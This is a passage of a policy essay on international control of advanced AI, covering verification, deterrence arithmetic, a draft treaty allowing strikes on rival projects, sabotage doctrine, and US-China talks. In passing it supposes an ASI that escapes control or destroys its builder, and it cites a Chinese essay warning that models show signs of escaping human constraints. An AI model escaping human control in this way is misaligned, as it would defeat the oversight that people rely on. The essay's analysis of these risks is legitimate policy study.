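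AI has no equivalent of the neutron count, which worked because the two missiles were physically different. A model is the same file whether its owner uses it for civilian or military work. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no physical measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

A closer parallel can be drawn for training. Kimpson compares the recordings of declared work to the templates used to check nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare each item with one they believe to be genuine. The template is the weak point in both cases, because a state that got a fake warhead accepted as the standard could pass off other fakes, and one that trained a model during the reference recording could hide more training later.

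### The argument that China would cheat

The fullest recent case against AI arms control comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They observe that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". They argue that the real competition is over computing power, models, engineers and electricity, and they think inspections or ceilings can't control any of these. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the part of the article that makes this argument and that they edited it.

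They also believe that China intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Since China is behind in advanced models and chips, in their view it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it caught up. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's violations of nuclear agreements. They want the United States to deny China chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

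Treaties provide for inspections because parties may cheat. If the United States expects China to cheat, that is a reason to reject a treaty without adequate inspections, but it doesn't settle whether inspections could be adequate. The difference between the two countries' legal systems is a concern, but it is also an argument for inspectors. American journalists, courts and employees would expose many American violations even without inspectors, so the United States would gain more than China from inspections of the other's territory.

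The Treaty of Versailles is weaker evidence than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. They say themselves that other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act, which is a failure of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of Germany had worked while it lasted.

The claim that nobody can count AI is convincing for models and uses, but much less so for chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling where advanced chips go, which requires tracking them. They admit that chips get past the current controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over a scheme that allegedly disguised the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling would weaken a treaty as well as an export ban, but a treaty might let inspectors look for smuggled chips inside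 China, which an export ban does not.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the main chokepoints in the supply of AI technology, such as chip-making tools, will last another five to ten years. Ansari cites a timetable of five and a half to eight years for developing secure counters and getting them into enough chips. If governments wait for a crisis before they start building the equipment, many more factories may be making chips by the time it is ready.

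## Enforcement, cheating and the threat of force

Inspections deter a government only if it expects to lose something when they catch it. A model simpler than Coe and Vaynman's shows how good the inspections would have to be. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats and nobody stops it, and loses C if others catch it in time, before it has finished its ASI. Let d be the chance that they do, and count honest compliance as zero. Cheating is then worth

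(1 − d)G − dC,

so the state complies when d is above G/(G + C).

If the gain from cheating is G = 10 and the penalty for being caught is C = 4, other states need about a 71% chance of catching the cheat to deter it. If the gain rises to G = 100, they need about 96%. Three independent checks that each missed 30% of violations would together catch about 97%, which is only just enough. Raising the penalty to C = 40 would bring the required chance back down to 71%, but there are few penalties that large that a rival would dare to impose on a nuclear-armed state.

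The prize may be smaller than the people racing for it think. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even human-level AI in the hands of one state would not overturn nuclear deterrence. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole strike under real conditions. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology. If they believe the prize is decisive, a treaty has to work at G = 100 whether or not Fearon is right.

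*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a much lower figure. In its example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, partly because a cheat risks losing the value of cooperation itself. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Inspectors in the example take 31 months on average to find a violation, which implies that the cheat needs about a year to finish. To cut the cheat's chance of success to 10%, they would have to find violations in about five months on average. A treaty that deters a calculating government can therefore still offer poor protection against a reckless one.

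Fast detection also reduces what a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement as more stable the less the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. If other states learned of a violation almost at once, the defector would have only hours to do something decisive.

### If the prize might destroy the winner

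The result changes sharply if leaders think an ASI could kill its builder. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose the loss would be 1,000, ten times the value of the prize. The expected gain from undetected cheating is then 100(1 − q) − 1,000q.

| Believed chance that the ASI destroys its builder | Expected gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed when C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96% |
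| 1% | 89 | 96% |
| 5% | 45 | 92% |
| 9% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | −10 | None |

A government that puts the danger at 5% needs nearly as much monitoring as one that sees no danger at all, while a government that puts it at 10% needs none. The turning point depends on the size of the loss, which is invented here, but there will be one, and leaders whose estimates fall on opposite sides of it would want very different treaties. RAND describes a study that similarly found that the race is either a prisoner's dilemma or a chance to cooperate, depending on how the two governments weigh the risks against the advantage of being first.

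Fear of ASI does not restrain a government that expects its rival to build one anyway, because that government would face the danger whatever it did and might prefer the risk from its own system. Inspections would still matter, to show each government that the other had stopped.

### Who would punish a cheat

The UGPT would send complaints to the United Nations. The Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but it needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The two states most likely to build an ASI are permanent members. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect a smaller state, as in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

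The MIRI draft provides a faster procedure, giving an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, where the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. But because the council needs both American and Chinese consent, either country could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a surprise inspection of its own data centre, which MIRI says needs the council's approval too. The draft partly compensates by letting each country investigate the other with its own intelligence services. This could produce good evidence, but the council could still fail to act on it.

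Sanctions work slowly, and they do not always work. The Security Council imposed them on Iran several times over its nuclear programme, and most ended after Iran accepted limits in 2015. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions that followed. A government that expected to finish an ASI within a year or two could endure sanctions until then.

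Cutting off the supply of chips is more promising because it slows the project itself. It would work best against a country with few chips and no factories to make them, and much less well against China. It also becomes less effective if Washington trades away its chip controls for something else. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as caught between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and predicted a course between the two.

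Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large clusters, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would let states punish a cheat within hours without killing anyone, but would also let a rival shut down much of a country's economy during an unrelated dispute. Secure versions of these off-switches still need years of research.

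### Article XII and the right to strike

Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build an ASI, including states that never joined. A party with credible evidence that the work is under way or imminent may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

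The article also requires the attacker to keep the action proportionate, reduce harm to civilians where practical, and publish a statement that names the target and the conditions for stopping. The attacker may not annex territory or use the threat of ASI as a pretext for changing a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms. A state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Others may still attack it if it later starts building an ASI.

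Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think the threat is essential to the ban and deters better when it is clear. They also hope that written conditions will make abuse harder. But the attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the United States and China can each block criticism of their own attacks.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read this to cover an imminent attack, but a training run is not an armed attack even on that reading. Parties could consent in advance to strikes on their own data centres, but not to strikes on anyone else's, and the Charter takes precedence over other treaties where they conflict.

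The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite show that states do use force in this way, but the results are less encouraging. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Iran rebuilt. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight months later the United States began a much larger campaign against Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States do, and either would find it much harder to keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles hit a data centre outside its capital.

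### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of an ASI must expect rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with covert sabotage of training runs and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres.

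Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it can do harm. MAIM can therefore work even if the state whose project is stopped never learns who was responsible. Their main red line, the point at which rivals would act, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no human involvement.

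Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having rivals wreck it. In the model above, this means C is close to zero, so only near-certain sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on defences and its refusal to slow down or negotiate would reveal its intentions.

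States probably can't be nearly certain that sabotage would stop an AI project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can return to a saved copy of a model after an attack, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about ASI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. A threat strong enough to deter might have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war much more likely.

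A bigger problem is knowing when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Companies also hand research over to AI gradually, and no single step seems to justify a war. MIRI also finds a circularity, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

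Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce an ASI, leaving time to act, and that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals, for example, have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how devastating it would have to be. The analogy is loose, because an attack that blacks out a country would be rare and obvious, whereas AI companies use AI in their research every day.

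Analysts also disagree about whether the attacks are feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Better security might make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

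Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that many of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government might attack without having adopted the policy. But a government that adopted MAIM would prepare attacks in advance and keep its own data centres vulnerable to attack, which would leave less time to reconsider in a crisis.

MIRI would move MAIM's red line back to chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see. MAIM would then be close to Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, except that the treaty's parties would have agreed on the line beforehand, while under MAIM each state may draw its own.

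### Whether a peace treaty could stand beside either

In a 2020 preprint, Draper wanted the UGPT to prevent pre-emptive attacks on an emerging ASI. Article XII permits attacks of this kind, and MAIM depends on them. A government following either scheme could therefore not fully honour such a peace treaty.

States that joined both treaties could narrow the conflict by declaring that a strike under Article XII counts as enforcement to which the target has consented, not as war. That would not cover states outside the MIRI agreement, which are most likely to need stopping. Covert sabotage might escape the peace treaty altogether. The UGPT bans cyber war, but according to the same preprint, lawyers treat a cyber operation as an armed attack only if it does a great deal of harm. The lower steps of MAIM could therefore continue below that threshold, though the treaty's sponsors would not want them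 to.

A peace treaty with no exceptions would also make a ban on ASI harder to enforce. If most of the penalty for cheating, C, came from the threat of force, removing that threat might lower C from 40 to 4. The chance of detection needed to deter a state from cheating for a decisive prize would then rise from 71% to 96%. An exception allowing force against cheaters would keep the threat but bring back the possibility of a preventive strike. The negotiators' choice would depend on how good the inspections are.

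Mazarr's alternative would fit a peace treaty much better than MAIM would. The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Both would gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient. Under MAIM, protecting data centres in this way would look like preparing to bid for dominance.

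Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop through a long series of small advances, arriving earlier in some fields than others, so that no single moment gives one side control. If he is right, neither government has a good reason to strike. But if one project pulled far ahead within months, the promise not to strike would protect it while it gained its lead. Mazarr's plan would help society cope with smaller accidents, but it would not stop either country from building an ASI that escaped control.

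### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent failed over a similar choice. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. Inspectors would then not have to judge whether a national plant for such work was peaceful, because no country would be allowed to have one.

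Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

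Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and arrangements for control would come later. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto. Most UN members at the time usually sided with Washington, so without the veto Moscow could not have blocked decisions it opposed.

Both governments had reason to fear going first. The Soviet Union could build bombs in secret if the United States disarmed relying only on a promise. If the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories first, it would have to stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and American scientists would still know how to make more after the stockpile was gone. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

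On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Historians disagree about whether more generous terms could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945 and probably would not have stopped it for any terms that Congress would have accepted. Hostility was already growing and contributed a good deal to the plan's failure, although Draper writes in a preprint that the failure resulted in the Cold War.

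Negotiating over ASI would be easier in one respect, since nobody has an ASI to give up. The MIRI draft also avoids Baruch's quarrel over the veto by giving one to each of the two main rivals, though this means the council cannot punish either. But countries would still quarrel over who gives up an advantage first. A halt to training would leave each country with the models it already had, and the best of these are American. China could reasonably see a halt as a way to make its second place permanent.

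### Offers and threats to win agreement

A reward for staying in the treaty can deter cheating just as a penalty can. Suppose compliance brings a benefit B, which a state loses if others catch it cheating. The state then complies when d is above G/(G + C + B). With G = 100, C = 4 and B = 36, the required probability of detection is again 71%, without any threat of war. The benefit has to be one that others can take away, so a regular supply of chips would deter better than a single payment at signing.

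Companies could receive rewards too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for instance by giving them distinct hardware. Firms that met the standards could sell to governments at a premium, and firms that refused could lose access to large markets. This might make rules on military use easier to check, but it would not stop a member from building a civilian ASI.

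*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, was published in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Salib and Goldstein argue that China fears being left behind and will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. They want Washington to be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give up that threat in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing.

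The proposal takes account of what each side wants, which Baruch's did not do well. But China can apply pressure too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The threat could also confirm Beijing's existing suspicions. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television had warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country's technology. Thorbecke would keep the talks entirely separate from the economic contest.

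China might also break its word. A former State Department arms control expert, writing for CFR, rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. Pressure has an advantage here over a reward given in advance, because Washington could apply it again after a violation. But pressure would persuade Beijing to sign only if Beijing believed it would stop once China complied. Keeping American chip controls after a deal would make that hard to believe, and lifting them would give China the hardware it needed to cheat.

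## What governments have been willing to negotiate

Two sets of talks on AI reached a decisive stage in the same week of November 2026. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tried to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year and discussed AI along with tariffs, soybeans and Iran. Nobody at either meeting proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), but the talks are the best available evidence of what limits on military AI the strongest states will accept.

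### How one state can stop the Geneva talks

The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of the convention's 128 parties formally objects. If each party had just a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be about 72%. In practice, objections tend to come from the states that have the weapon or want it, rather than at random.

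The consensus rule is meant to keep the great powers in the negotiations, and they take part because the other parties cannot outvote them. Under this rule, the parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, when no major army thought it needed them.

States have found it much harder to agree on autonomous weapons. They began discussing them at the CCW in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group finished in September 2026 with a report that supporters of a treaty thought had been badly weakened, and states continued the argument at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November.

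### Five days in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, at the start of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened next. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the wording the delegates were fighting over.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Most delegations backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen were willing to try in a single year. The most widely quoted count is from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting negotiations or being open to them. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of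 its parties.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. To win them over, the majority kept weakening its own text:

1. States would negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, they would negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly specified and codified existing law.
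3. By Friday night, they would produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, which they presumed would be a protocol.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. In the version they adopted, they would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. If that is right, the majority's concessions on content could not have won Russia's consent, because the head of its delegation had no authority to give it.

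### What the new mandate is worth

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The CCW group's task is less defined, because it knows only that it is writing an instrument, not that the instrument will be a convention. Taking out "prohibitions and restrictions" also removed the only indication of what the instrument would contain, since those are the two tiers that many states want.

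Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. The result is a small step forward. The group must now write an instrument, whereas its previous task was only to formulate elements of one. But any party can block the draft in the group, and again when states decide on its legal form. The timetable also looks slow compared with the pace of the technology. In the British hacking tests, models took about eight months to go from beating their first network to beating the hardest.

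### Majorities at the United Nations

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and the results there have been very different. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to five for a resolution urging the CCW group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. Only three other states joined the United States and Russia in voting against it. A year earlier, under President Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution. These resolutions are recommendations, so they don't oblige either country to do anything.

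The Assembly has also addressed military AI beyond autonomous weapons. One of its resolutions led to the June 2026 exchange, which covered targeting software, decision-support systems and nuclear command. The United States did not attend. Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", and the participants agreed on little except that further consultation would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested using the months before the Assembly's autumn session to consider possible next steps.

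Many participants insisted that people, not machines, must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States and China had already agreed on this limit.

### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules on AI weapons will have to look elsewhere. A willing government can host a conference, as Canada did for land mines in 1997 and Norway did for cluster munitions in 2008, or the UN General Assembly can call one by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 nuclear ban.

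A majority of states could probably write a good treaty on autonomous weapons. It could define the prohibited weapons, discourage companies in member states from supplying them, and specify what "meaningful human control" means. Many countries can build these weapons, so a treaty that bound 100 of them would impose a real restraint even if the countries with the largest armies did not join.

A weapons ban can lose members that have a dangerous neighbour that never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the land mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. A state in their position would be at least as reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

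A majority treaty can also make a later deal with the great powers harder. In 2011 the United States and other large producers of cluster munitions proposed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned older models and allowed newer ones. About 50 states, most of which had already accepted the complete ban, refused because they thought a second, weaker treaty would make the weapon acceptable again. They may have been right, but their refusal left the largest stockpiles outside any agreement.

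An agreement between the United States and China would do much more to prevent ASI than a treaty among 150 states with no prospect of building it. The larger treaty might deny a developer somewhere to move to, but the main projects would continue. The talks between the two governments therefore matter a great deal, even though they have had little substance.

### From nuclear launch to "super intelligence"

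In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rule covers the use of AI only in that final decision, and it came with no inspections and no definition of control.

Chinese and American officials met to discuss AI in May 2024, and then not again for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian, who works at a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

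The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks. China's commerce ministry counts it as part of the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the session at a bank's offices in New York. Thorbecke recommends nearly the opposite approach, keeping AI safety apart from the economic contest. The trade setting also puts economic officials in charge of questions that belong partly to the two countries' armed forces.

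On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' record of that day's talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), gives a different account. In it, Xi says that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". He also says that they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which is most naturally read as a complaint about American chip controls. But Xi did not ask for a limit on development either, so Trump's summary of the Chinese position was less wrong than it first appears.

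The two governments then announced the same two results in different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reported a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the new term "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese bulletin did not use it. The difference is harmless in itself, but it suggests some caution about other agreements known only from American accounts.

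### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The most interesting of these is the reported understanding on military decisions. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said on American television that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions.

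Under the first version of Bessent's rule, a person would have had to take part in choosing each of the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign. The second version would have required a person to take part only in the decision to start the campaign, and software could have chosen every target. Governments are unlikely to start a war without human involvement anyway, so the second version would barely constrain them.

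Even the first version is looser than it looks, because an officer who glances at a screen is "involved". The 2024 statement also kept the decision itself under human control, while Bessent spoke of decisions that the AI makes, which gives the human a smaller role.

China's record contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for ensuring "that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions or operations. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. The public record does not show which happened. If only one party has stated a rule, it has little basis for accusing the other of breaking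 it.

A week after Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026).

Trump gave an even vaguer account of Shenzhen, telling an interviewer that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but had not discussed what the minimum was. On the same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control the technology. Both remarks are in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They mark a small shift from September, when he wanted no change at all.

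### Whether the November exchange happened

The September announcements included a promise of a further exchange on AI in November. Bessent set out its agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance this work.

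The U.S.-China AI talks were still due on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two countries' leaders discussed AI on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials by the end of the month.

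So the exchange took place only if a conversation between the two presidents counts. It may count, since the announcements never specified who would take part. But presidents do not compare testing methods, so the technical half of Bessent's agenda seems not to have been addressed yet.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), written before Shenzhen, the political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that these arrangements are confidence-building measures, meant to reduce the risk of an accidental war, and should not be judged as arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

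An agreement can be useful without removing weapons. The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 removed no missiles, and hardly anyone calls it a failure for that reason. Lonergan thinks the United States and China both have a motive for such measures. Although they are competing hard, both fear miscalculation. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. China also worries that AI might threaten the Communist Party's security, a concern the United States does not share.

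An incident channel helps only if its messages help the other country tell an accident from an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent from one country damages a power grid in another, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the first country would send an alert after 80% of accidents but only 30% of attacks, an alert lowers the victim's estimate that it was an attack from 50% to 27%. If it would send alerts equally often in both cases, the estimate stays at 50%.

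The absence of an alert also changes the estimate, which rises to 78% in the first case. A government that failed to send a warning because a company had not told it about the accident would look guiltier than if the channel had never existed. The missing details, such as who must report to whom and how quickly, therefore matter more than they seem to.

A government may also refuse to take a call during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

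Others have wanted more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The analyst Paul Triolo thought the two governments might define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation, though he did not expect arms control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects McGuire's idea because it amounts to arms control, and considers even Triolo's too ambitious for the next phase.

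CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Scharre and Lamberth's survey, was more hopeful about military AI in particular. It called this the most tractable subject for the two countries because both want to avoid an unintended war. It thought talks could, at best, keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from getting worse. The record since then supports this view reasonably well, since nearly all the specific things the two governments have discussed concern accidents and human control.

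### What Washington refuses at home

The American government has also refused to accept any restrictions from one of its suppliers on its military use of AI. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

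The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's security argument that a company able to influence its models after selling them might interfere with how the military used them. In August, a California court had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

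Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses, one of which overlaps with the understanding that Bessent announced two months after the court's ruling. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the dispute does not necessarily show that the Pentagon wants machines to fight without people. A government can accept a limit and still deny that a contractor has the right to impose it.

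The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence about who would interpret and enforce a limit. The Pentagon can interpret its own policy and change it. The understanding with Xi, as far as anyone knows, leaves each government to judge its own conduct. Anthropic's terms would have given an outsider a say, and so would a treaty with inspectors. The administration would not accept this from an American company, so it seems unlikely to accept it readily from China, although China could offer the same restraint in return and Anthropic could not.

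Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead in AI, and Bessent has called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration is willing to limit China's capabilities, however. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

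### Chinese warnings and a British proposal

Chinese officials and publications have become more outspoken about the dangers. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calling this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

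An essay in a party journal signals what officials are allowed to say and think, which matters in China, but it is not a negotiating position. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan also calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. China's record on autonomous weapons suggests how it might reconcile the two aims. In 2018 it told the CCW that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not extend the offer to developing them. Chinese laboratories could therefore have continued building these weapons under such a ban.

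In the newest proposal, made on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

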